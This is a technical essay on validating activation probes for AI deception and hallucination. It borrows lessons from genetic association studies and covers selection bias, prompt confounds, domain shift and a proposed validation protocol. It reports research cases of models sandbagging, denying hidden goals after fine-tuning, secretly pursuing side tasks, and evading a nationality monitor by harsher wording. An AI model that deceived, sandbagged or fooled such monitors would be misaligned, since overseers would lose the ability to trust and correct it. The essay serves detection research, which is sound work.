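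Population structure is a different problem, because it produces false associations that replicate. Suppose a harmless variant has a frequency of 30% in one ancestral group and 20% in another. If the first group makes up 80% of the patients but only 50% of the healthy people, the variant's frequency is 28% in patients and 25% in healthy people. With 10,000 patients and 10,000 healthy people, that difference is 6.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value far below the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. A larger sample makes the false association more significant, and a replication that recruits people in the same way will reproduce it.

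Prompt templates can confound a probe much as ancestry confounds a genetic study. If most deceptive examples use one template and most honest ones use another, features that respond to the template can pass even a strict selection threshold, and then a test on fresh prompts from the same source. Geneticists reduce the problem by including the main patterns of ancestry in their statistical model. Probe builders can often do better by using each template equally often in deceptive and honest examples.

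### Polygenic scores in other populations

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up a person's genetic variants, each multiplied by a weight from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), just as a linear probe adds up weighted activations. Forde and colleagues note that weights inflated by selection can make predictions for new people less accurate, and shrinking the weights can recover some of the lost accuracy.

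Shrinkage can't correct the loss of accuracy when a score is used in people of another ancestry. Scores developed in Europeans generally predict less well in other groups, usually with the largest loss in people of African ancestry. Most scores have been developed in Europeans because most of the data come from them. In the 100 papers that Palmer and Pe'er analysed, 88% of the people in the discovery samples had European ancestry.

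Much of the loss in a new population comes from variants that are only markers for a nearby variant that affects the trait. Suppose a marker's correlation with that variant is 0.9 in the original population but 0.5 in another. The marker captures 81% of the variant's contribution in the first population and 25% in the second, so less than a third of its predictive value remains. An infinite sample from the first population would remove all selection bias but leave this loss unchanged. A correction for the winner's curse estimates the marker's true effect in the original population, which differs from its effect in the new one.

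*High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* argues that different populations often share the variants that cause disease. A genetic risk score can therefore fail in a new population even when the causal variants are the same. Similarly, a feature that tracks apologies may detect deception in customer service but miss it in computer code, even if the model represents deception the same way in both.

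The two kinds of loss also affect different candidates. Selection bias is greatest for those that barely passed. But Palmer and Pe’er found that when ancestry differed between discovery and replication, the loci with the strongest expected evidence fell furthest short of predictions. They could not fully separate the effects of ancestry and misreported sample sizes, because only four of the 13 papers with different ancestries gave accurate sizes for each locus. Still, if a feature selected by a wide margin does much worse on new data, a change in the data is a more likely cause than selection bias.

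### Where the comparison fails

Any laboratory can test the same genetic variant on new people because it has a fixed place in the genome, but a feature belongs to one dictionary for one layer of one model, and a retrained dictionary may have no exact counterpart. Geneticists could also agree on a single threshold because they all search the same genome. Probe builders search dictionaries of different sizes, as well as many layers and prompts, so each search needs its own threshold.

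The signals differ even more in strength. A common variant that changes the odds of depression by 4.4% per copy has an AUROC of about 0.508, while a single good feature may reach 0.90. With 1,000 examples per class, the feature would be about 30 null standard errors above chance, and the variant would be less than one. Most of the shrinkage in genetics comes from barely detectable effects, so GWAS replication rates are too pessimistic for strong probes. They are more relevant to searches for weak features in a few dozen examples, which resemble the candidate-gene studies.

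New data are also much easier for probe builders to get than for geneticists, who have to recruit thousands more patients. A language model can write thousands of labelled prompts in an afternoon, so probe builders can often re-test on fresh data where geneticists would have to rely on a statistical correction. But prompts from one generator are like new patients from the same clinic. Although they can reveal selection bias, they share the generator's typical wording and can't replace real cases of deception or misuse, which are still hard to collect.

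## Accuracy lost to new domains, confounds and retrained dictionaries

A score corrected for selection describes a probe's accuracy on data like the data its builders used. Operators run probes on other data, such as questions on other subjects, other kinds of lies, and prompts that follow no template. In published tests, a probe's accuracy usually falls several times more on such data than it does after correction for selection, and splitting, shrinkage and knockoffs cannot recover the accuracy lost on new data.

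### Hallucination neurons in other domains

*H-Neurons* looks for neurons that predict wrong answers to trivia questions. The researchers sampled several answers to each question in the public TriviaQA set and marked them right or wrong. On the tokens that state the answer, they measured each neuron's contribution as the size of the vector it adds divided by the size of its layer's whole output. They then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to predict wrong answers from these contributions, and called the neurons with positive weights "hallucination neurons". These made up at most 35 in every 100,000 neurons.

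The classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA and then tested on other question sets too. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 79% on TriviaQA, 69% on another set of general questions, 71% on biomedical questions, and 81% on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. Accuracy on this last set varied widely between models, and the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B got only 43% right, less than a classifier built on random neurons.

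In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) repeated the search separately in six domains: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions per domain, and tested every classifier on every domain. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on held-out questions from their own domain and 0.563 on the other domains. They therefore lost 78% of their advantage over chance (0.5), though Vaddi and Vaddi describe the drop as a loss of about 28% of discriminative power.

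Selection bias cannot explain the drop, because the 0.783 comes from questions outside the training set. A perfect correction for selection would barely change that figure, and the trivia classifiers would still average only 0.58 on legal questions.

The test may exaggerate how much hallucination differs between subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong moral judgement or a misread tone in financial news. The classifiers were therefore tested on a new task as well as a new subject. Transfer worked best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains need structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice tests, which could explain the result too.

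Some classifiers scored far below 0.5. One trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgement, which Vaddi and Vaddi take as a sign that some neurons indicate errors in one domain and correct answers in another. Chance may have contributed. The three lowest scores they highlight all come from tests on moral judgement, where one of the models had only 26 test answers. With 13 right and 13 wrong answers, a useless classifier's AUROC has a standard error of 0.115. Picking out the lowest of 150 cross-domain scores also makes an extreme value more likely.

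Transfer works much better between sets of factual questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran the search on Gemma 3 4B with trivia, biomedical questions and questions typed into a search engine. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten tries or in none, which makes the two classes easier to separate. The average AUROC was 0.827 on the kind of question used for training and 0.726 on the other two kinds, so 69% of the margin above chance remained.

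The classifiers' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings. The classifier trained on search-engine questions had an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was only 54%. An operator would need labelled examples from the new domain to set a new threshold.

A single feature can fail for the simpler reason that it detects a phrase in one language and not the phrase's meaning, even if it detects that phrase almost perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One feature from a dictionary of 131,000 features had an AUROC of 0.99 on English test sentences and 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the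 French one.

They also checked whether irrelevant features caused such failures. For each of three tasks, they asked a language model to rank the top eight features by relevance. On two of the tasks, a probe using only the most relevant feature did better on the changed data than one using all eight, by 0.02 and 0.05 AUROC, but these gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the new data. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that stopped working, which a stricter selection step would not have prevented.

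### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports a similar drop for deception. The researchers trained five linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B using 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. The probes used only the activations on the fact itself.

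The five AUROCs ranged from 0.948 to 1.000 on held-out facts, but from 0.571 to 0.722 on a pool of 796 examples from two other datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes detected 1.8% to 7.5% of the deceptive answers in the pool.

The two datasets in the pool gave very different results. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer, and only the preceding instructions determine whether it is a lie. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on this dataset. In Roleplaying, the instructions are the same and the answers differ, and the best probe reached only 0.706. Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 examples, so the pooled scores mostly reflect that dataset. They would have been much higher with equal numbers of examples from each.

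The study also tested probes for two other behaviours, and their detection rates at 1% false alarms fell much further than their AUROCs. Both probes learn how much weight to give each token. The first, which looked for high-stakes conversations, had an AUROC of 0.996 on synthetic prompts and 0.755 on real conversations, while its detection rate fell from 94% to 7%. The second looked for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. When the subject changed to arithmetic, its AUROC was still 0.861, but its detection rate fell from 87% to 5%. The 7% and 5% rates assume a threshold set on the new data, so an operator who kept the old threshold could also get many more false alarms.

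### Choosing components that transfer

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Roleplaying and tested them on other kinds of deception, including insider trading and sandbagging. They projected the activations onto the first 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. They then looked for a small subset of these components on which a probe trained on Roleplaying would still detect the other kinds of deception.

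| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search behind the near-complete recovery in the second row used labelled examples of the new kind of deception. It started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on those examples. Yoo and Skapars scored each subset on examples the search had not used, so the result should contain little selection bias. But an operator facing an unfamiliar kind of deception would not have the labels, and Yoo and Skapars call these scores an upper bound.

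The third row is closer to what an operator could expect. A language model read the Roleplaying examples at the two extremes of each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely the difference was to matter in other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in each of two runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the first two rows for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Some information from other domains may still have leaked in, because they used a layer that earlier researchers had found to have the best cross-domain AUROC.

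A probe restricted to the components with the highest weights in the original probe transferred about as well as the full probe. The weights from the Roleplaying data alone therefore did not indicate which components would work elsewhere.

### Templates and tell-tale phrases

A confound is something that differs between the classes in the builder's data but has no fixed connection to the property of interest. Suppose 90% of the deceptive examples and 10% of the honest ones use the same prompt template. A probe that detects only the template has an AUROC of

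0.5 + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90

A random split gives the training, selection and test sets roughly the same proportions, so the test score is also about 0.90. Neither more data nor a correction for selection removes this error, just as neither removes confounding by ancestry in genetics. The AUROC falls to 0.50 if honest and deceptive conversations in real use are equally likely to follow the template.

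A probe's accuracy can depend on a confound as small as a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The probe used only the last token, and in the dataset AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often, while human texts more often ended in a space. An ordinary logistic regression on the activations also relied on punctuation, so avoiding dictionaries would not have solved the problem.

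Instructions to be honest or deceptive create a less visible confound. Probe builders often leave the instruction's tokens out of the probe's input, but a model's activations on later tokens carry information about earlier text. If the instruction is the only difference between the classes, a test on that dataset cannot show whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or a trace of the word "deceptive".

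In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) designed tests to separate such explanations. They had three language models answer yes-or-no questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 answers, which a person reviewed. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The user receives the same false information whether or not one considers playing a part to be lying.

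In the basic test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In a stricter version, the true and false answers both follow the role-play prompt. In a third test, which sets truth against obedience, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that detects obedience will score the wrong one as more truthful.

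The table shows AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| How the builders trained the probe | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
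| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes look useful when the prompt reveals the label but do worse than guessing when it doesn't. The fourth performs almost the same in both cases, probably because its builders paired true and false answers to the same prompt, so the prompt gave no clue to the label during training. But it still almost completely fails to distinguish truth from obedience.

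Von Klinski and colleagues built the fifth probe to avoid these confounds. Some of its training examples instruct the model to answer wrongly, so the obedient answer is false. The researchers acknowledge that the probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confound. Its score of 0.976 with the same role-play prompt is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such roles.

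Other confounds probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

### Features that change when the dictionary is retrained

Retraining a dictionary can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed. Just 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B appeared under different seeds. The overlap was higher for SAEs that encourage sparsity with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features.

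The amount of training text matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They paired up features across dictionaries and counted a pair as the same only if the angle between the two features was less than about 46 degrees, both for the direction that activates the feature and for the direction the feature adds back to the activation.

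| Training tokens | TopK-type dictionary | L1-type dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These percentages may be higher than an operator would see after a complete retraining. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example feature pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests the dictionaries started from the same random values.

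Probes built on the smaller dictionaries were nearly as accurate. In two L1-type dictionaries with 16,000 features, the best single feature for each concept averaged 0.756 and 0.791 accuracy after 5 million tokens, compared with 0.805 and 0.808 after 500 million. Most of the features had changed, but a search could still find one that worked almost as well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation. Features that recur across seeds carry most of the information useful for prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of them span similar sets of directions in each run, so the SAEs seem to divide up the same information differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, found that in image models, removing a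 feature had nearly the same effect as removing its closest match from another seed for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

### Why L1 selection picks different neurons each time

Selection can be unstable even when the features stay fixed. Suppose two neurons carry almost the same signal and the classifier must put a total weight of w on that signal. An L1 penalty is |w| whether one neuron gets all the weight or the two share it, so small random differences in the sample determine which neuron the classifier keeps. An L2 penalty sums the squared weights, which gives w² for one neuron but only w²/2 for an even split, so the classifier keeps both.

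Cavus and colleagues found this pattern in hallucination neurons. Of the 22 neurons they selected across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the method left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled trivia questions, the average overlap between two selections, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either selection, was 0.47. For two lists of ten neurons, that means about six in common. The neurons with the largest weights under an L2 penalty overlapped with the selected ones by at most 25%. Vaddi and Vaddi also got an average overlap of 0.47 when they changed only the random seed.

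The choice of neurons can change completely without much loss of accuracy. Cavus and colleagues selected one set of neurons on search-engine questions and another on biomedical questions, and the two sets had no neurons in common. Yet the classifier trained on the search-engine questions had an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical ones. Vankadaru and colleagues similarly found that 500 random neurons from a good layer did as well as selected ones. Accuracy can also be lost when the feature stays the same, as it was when the "living room" feature's accuracy fell sharply in French.

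A researcher who says that a particular neuron represents hallucination therefore needs to show that the same neuron keeps being selected, and preferably that its correlated neighbours could not replace it. An operator of the probe needs only stable accuracy. Training a new dictionary does not affect a probe that keeps using the old one. If the operator switches, the old feature may have no counterpart in the new dictionary, and finding a replacement requires another search with its own selection bias.

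### How these losses compare with selection bias

The table compares losses by the share of the margin above guessing that remained. The first two rows are selection losses from earlier re-tests. The figures for the October 2026 study are averages over all five probes, because reporting only the best probe on the new data would introduce selection bias. The figures for the lie detectors are medians over nine existing probes.

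| What changed | Study | Before | After | Margin left | Role of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for choosing among 23 prompts | Natarajan and colleagues | 0.797 | about 0.77 | 90–93% | The whole loss |
| Median seed instead of the best of 100 | Kramár and colleagues | 0.838 | 0.824 | 96% | At most the whole loss |
| Dictionary trained on 1% of the tokens (accuracy) | Ghosh and colleagues | 0.807 | 0.774 | 89% | Probably small |
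| Subject of factual questions | Cavus and colleagues | 0.827 | 0.726 | 69% | Small |
| Synthetic prompts to real conversations | *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | 0.961 | 0.728 | 49% | Small |
| Prompt no longer reveals the label | von Klinski and colleagues | 0.899 | 0.655 | 39% | Affects two probes |
| Kind of deception | *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | 0.989 | 0.671 | 35% | Small |
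| English to French | Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.64 | 29% | One example, chosen to explain a failure |
| Subject and task | Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.783 | 0.563 | 22% | Small |

The two selection rows come from choices among finished probes, and a dictionary search with few examples can lose far more accuracy. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that, for a probe chosen with plenty of data, a change of domain or prompt usually threatens accuracy more than selection does.

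Some of these comparisons mix the two kinds of loss. Kantamneni and colleagues used the "living room" feature to illustrate a failure they had already noticed, so its drop is probably larger than a typical feature's. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer for two of the nine probes by performance on other role-play data, because the usual method picked very early layers. This gave those two probes an advantage, so the median loss may be slightly too small.

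The table leaves out Yoo and Skapars' 0.929 on insider trading, because the search behind it used labels from the new domain.

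## A validation procedure for a probe chosen from a large dictionary

A validation should separately measure how much accuracy the probe loses after correction for selection and how much it loses on new data, because the two losses have different remedies. The order of the steps also matters, because test data are no longer fresh once someone has used the results to change the probe.

| Step | Reason | Origin |
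|---|---|---|
| 1. Log every candidate, including abandoned ones | Corrections depend on how wide the search was | Proposal |
| 2. Group related examples and split by group | Related examples on both sides of a split distort the score | Published practice |
| 3. Rank features on training data and choose among finished probes on a selection set | The test set stays untouched | Published practice |
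| 4. Freeze the features, weights, layer, pooling and threshold | Any later change reopens the search | Published practice |
| 5. Score the frozen probe once on fresh data | This score has no selection bias | Published practice |
| 6. Score simpler detectors on the same examples | The dictionary search may have added nothing | Published practice |
| 7. Test on whole datasets that played no part in development | A random split keeps the same confounds on both sides | Published practice |
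| 8. Report each loss separately | More data can fix one loss and leave another unchanged | Proposal |

Researchers already follow the steps marked as published practice, though seldom all of them in one study. Combining the eight is also a proposal.

### The log and the split

Asiaee recommends that researchers who scan K components either apply a Bonferroni correction or state that selection makes their intervals optimistic. The correction requires knowing K, and teams can easily lose count. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, reports that two researchers and their coding agents built about 290 detectors in a month and tried them on 27 kinds of data.

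The log should list each candidate's dictionary, layer, pooling method, training data and score, along with the examples used to compute the score. It should also record each time someone changed the search after seeing a result.

The data then go into training, selection and test sets, with related examples kept in the same set. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tuned their lie detectors on 3,000 answers produced with 20 system prompts, and tested them on about 5,000 answers produced with 128 other prompts. The trivia questions also differed between the two sets. A setting that suited only the 20 tuning prompts would not have raised the test score.

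### Freezing the probe and its threshold

Freezing a probe means fixing every step that turns activations into an alarm, including how the code averages over tokens. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reported that its deception probe, which several later studies use as a baseline, had a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying a discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The method averages the token scores within each response, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole responses instead, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

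AUROC could not have revealed this problem because it does not use a threshold. A builder can catch such errors by storing the threshold with the scoring code and counting false alarms on the honest selection examples before opening the test set.

An independent researcher's forum post gives a small example of a frozen protocol. The researcher's probes, trained on role-playing answers, had ranked sandbagging answers backwards. To find out whether the pooling rule mattered, the researcher explored Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and used the Llama data to choose a rule that averages only the last four tokens. The researcher then fixed the main measurement before running it on Llama 3.2 3B. This measurement compared how replacing each response with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer affected results under the two pooling rules.

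| Pooling rule | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448 over 912 responses. The researcher later found that the code had assembled some training responses incorrectly. Fixing this gave a difference of 0.395, which the researcher reported as a separate check, keeping 0.400 as the planned result.

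The researcher chose the four-token rule on other models, so a search over pooling rules cannot explain the difference. However, the test was not entirely fresh, because the third model belongs to the same family as one of the exploratory models and had appeared in the researcher's earlier study, and the responses came from the same public datasets. The probe was also not useful under the frozen protocol, since none of the four AUROCs is above 0.58.

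### How many examples the test needs

The formula for the noise in a useless feature's score is too pessimistic for a good probe. For a true AUROC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, a common approximation is

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

The table gives the resulting 95% intervals for equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers. The last column is for a detection rate of 60% at a threshold chosen beforehand.

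| Deceptive answers | AUROC of 0.80 | AUROC of 0.90 | Detection rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.09 | ±0.06 | ±14 points |
| 200 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.01 | ±3 points |

A test with 50 deceptive answers cannot distinguish a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 from one with 0.86. For small test sets, confidence intervals should be at least as wide as the approximation used here gives, because Rink and Brannath found that intervals based on it missed the true AUROC too often.

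With 50 deceptive answers, raising the number of honest answers from 50 to 3,000 narrows the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.90 only from ±0.063 to ±0.057. The extra honest answers help much more in estimating the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent honest answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 honest answers, its false-alarm rate is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

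A probe needs a false-alarm rate well below 0.1% to pass that test reliably. A probe with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no false alarms in 3,000 answers only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.02% would do so 55% of the time. With three false alarms, the upper bound rises to about 0.26%. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, so 3,000 answers from 100 conversations give a much weaker guarantee.

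Rink and Brannath describe a standard split as 50% of the data for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing. Probe builders would do better to first decide how narrow a confidence interval they need, then set aside enough deceptive and honest answers for testing to achieve it, and use the rest to search the dictionary.

### Simpler detectors and unfamiliar datasets

The first comparison is with a dense probe, a logistic regression on the raw activations of the same layer. The second is with a probe on the same number of randomly chosen features. If the selected features do no better than the dense probe, the search has produced at most a more readable probe. If they do no better than the random features, the search has not shown that those particular features matter.

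The third comparison is with a monitor that reads only the text. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) evaluates deception probes by how much better a monitor performs with access to activations than without it. The improvement can be small even for a very accurate probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Probes take far less compute to run, so a probe can still be the better choice when the two perform equally well.

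Asiaee advises scoring both methods on the same examples, because the paired difference often varies much less than two separate estimates. For AUROC, a builder can resample the test examples many times, score both methods on each resample, and compute an interval from the differences.

A crude clue can also serve as a baseline. In the forum researcher's sandbagging data, the name of the source dataset alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. In a less obvious case, EleutherAI used 120 trivia questions, half of which a Gemma model always answered correctly and half always incorrectly. Every question was paired with the same denial of knowing the answer. Three text-only judges still detected the false denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. EleutherAI's controls suggest that the judges used their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer.

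For step 7, the builder should choose the unfamiliar datasets before seeing any scores on them, and then report the results on all of them. In Cadenza Labs' competition *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams created the datasets, and the organisers run each submitted detector on test data that the entrants never see. EleutherAI trained more than ten probes for the competition, and they often did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on the leaderboard data. A builder outside such a competition could use another group's dataset, such as *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic collection of scenarios for AI agents in several domains, provided that it was not used in training.

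The threshold has to stay frozen when the probe is tested on the new datasets. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. On these models, the Apollo probe's median AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked the answers to some extent, but its balanced accuracy at the old threshold was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Adjusting a detector to a new environment is another round of selection. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model a follow-up question about its conduct and applied their probes to the activations after that question. In one environment they used a more specific question because long episodes had caused false alarms. If a builder discovers such a problem in the test episodes and adjusts the detector to fix it, the score on those episodes is no longer a held-out score.

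### A hypothetical report

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 1,000 deceptive and 5,000 honest answers, each from a separate scenario. It puts 400 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers into the training set, 200 deceptive and 1,000 honest into the selection set, and 400 deceptive and 3,000 honest into the test set.

The dictionary has 32,768 features. The team tries two pooling methods, the maximum and the mean over tokens, which gives 65,536 feature scores to log. For each pooling method, it ranks the features on the training data and fits a logistic regression to each of the top 1, top 16 and top 128. Of the six finished probes, the one with 16 features and maximum pooling has the highest AUROC on the selection set. The team sets this probe's threshold to flag 10 of the 1,000 honest answers in the selection set, then freezes everything before opening the test set.

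| Measurement | Hypothetical result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AUROC on the training set | 0.96 |
| AUROC on the selection set, best of six probes | 0.91 |
| AUROC on the test set | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) |
| Surviving share of the selection score | 98% (93% to 103%) |
| Deceptive test answers caught | 140 of 400, or 35% (30% to 40%) |
| False alarms on the test set | 42 of 3,000, or 1.4% (1.0% to 1.9%) |
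| Dense probe on the test set | 0.92 |
| 16 random features on the test set, average of 100 draws | 0.70 |
| Text-only monitor on the test set | 0.86 |
| AUROC on three unfamiliar datasets | 0.81, 0.74 and 0.58 |

The drop from 0.96 to 0.91 comes from ranking features and fitting weights on the same answers. If the team had kept no selection set and reported 0.96, the surviving share would have been 87%. The further drop to 0.90 is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Even if the six probes had been equally good and made independent errors, choosing the best would have inflated its selection score by only about 0.02.

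The loss is larger on the unfamiliar datasets, where the average AUROC is 0.71 and about 53% of the test score's margin above guessing remains. The false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold also exceeds the team's 1% target, which is unsurprising because only ten selection answers determined the threshold.

The dense probe beat the selected one by 0.02. Suppose the paired interval for this difference runs from 0.005 to 0.035, and the team had decided beforehand to deploy the dense probe if it was clearly better. The team would then deploy the dense probe and keep the 16 features to help understand its alarms. Choosing between two probes by test score introduces some selection bias, but here it would be at most about 0.006.

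### When no fresh data remain

New examples are usually better than a statistical correction, even if they cover only some of the situations where the probe will be used. Splitting the old data again at random does not produce an independent test set, because the team chose its features, layer or pooling method after seeing all of the data.

If new examples are out of reach, the right method depends on how the search ran:

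- If code can repeat the whole search, the team can use nested cross-validation or the bootstrap.
- If the candidates are a few finished probes trained on other data, Rink and Brannath's lower bound is suitable.
- If only the features' scores survive, the shrinkage methods can give a rough correction.
- If nobody knows what the team tried, the score should carry a warning that it follows an unrecorded search.

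The log matters because the lower bound on a detector's AUROC depends on how many candidates it was chosen from. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on 400 deceptive and 3,000 honest answers, with a standard error of about 0.0105. If the team fixed the detector in advance, the 95% lower bound is about 0.88. If it was the best of 20 finished probes, a Bonferroni correction lowers the bound to about 0.87. If it was the best single feature out of 32,768, counting both directions, the bound is about 0.85. With far fewer answers, the last bound would be too low to be useful.

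### Deception is rare and hard to label

Splitting the data carefully cannot help if the labels are wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need to evaluate such detectors. The paper concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling such deception requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which is difficult.

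A deceptive-looking act may be a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned in training to judge loan applications with a bias against certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model described those applicants more critically instead. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. A model that role-plays a liar may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

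Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by labelling "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Their training data consist of cases where an answer contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, so the label can be determined from the transcript alone. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another language model's judgements as the standard. Smith and colleagues consider this approach helpful but insufficient on its own. It also misses deception by omission, which EleutherAI expects to matter more as agents take on longer tasks.

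The effect of random label errors is easy to calculate. If a fraction ε of the labels in each class is wrong, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(true AUROC − 0.5)

A label error rate of 0.74% removes about 1.5% of the margin above guessing. At 10%, a perfect probe would score 0.90. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, since a search can select features that predict the mistakes. For instance, if the builder labels every role-play as deception, a feature that detects role-play will look like a deception feature.

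When deception is rare, even a small labelling error rate is serious. Suppose one answer in 1,000 in real traffic is deceptive and the labelling method is wrong 0.74% of the time. About 88% of the answers it labels deceptive would be honest, so people would have to check the answers labelled deceptive before using them as positives.

Models trained to lie provide more examples, but some may believe what they say. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model trained to treat its user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. The researchers built 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief, but acknowledge that this approach is circular, because testers can include only lies they can already detect by some method. Those lies may be easier to detect than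 others.

A report should name the exact label on which a probe's accuracy was measured. If the probe was tested on statements that contradict earlier text, the report should not call the result its accuracy at detecting deception.

### Data held back and monitors that change

Holding examples back weakens the search only slightly when examples are plentiful, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 per class. If real cases are scarce, a builder can train on artificial ones and keep all the real ones for testing. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly trained largely on artificial conversations, many with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and used long runs by agents with tools for their main tests. In one test, two fine-tuned models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. A threshold carried over from the original kind of data caught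 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the truthful ones.

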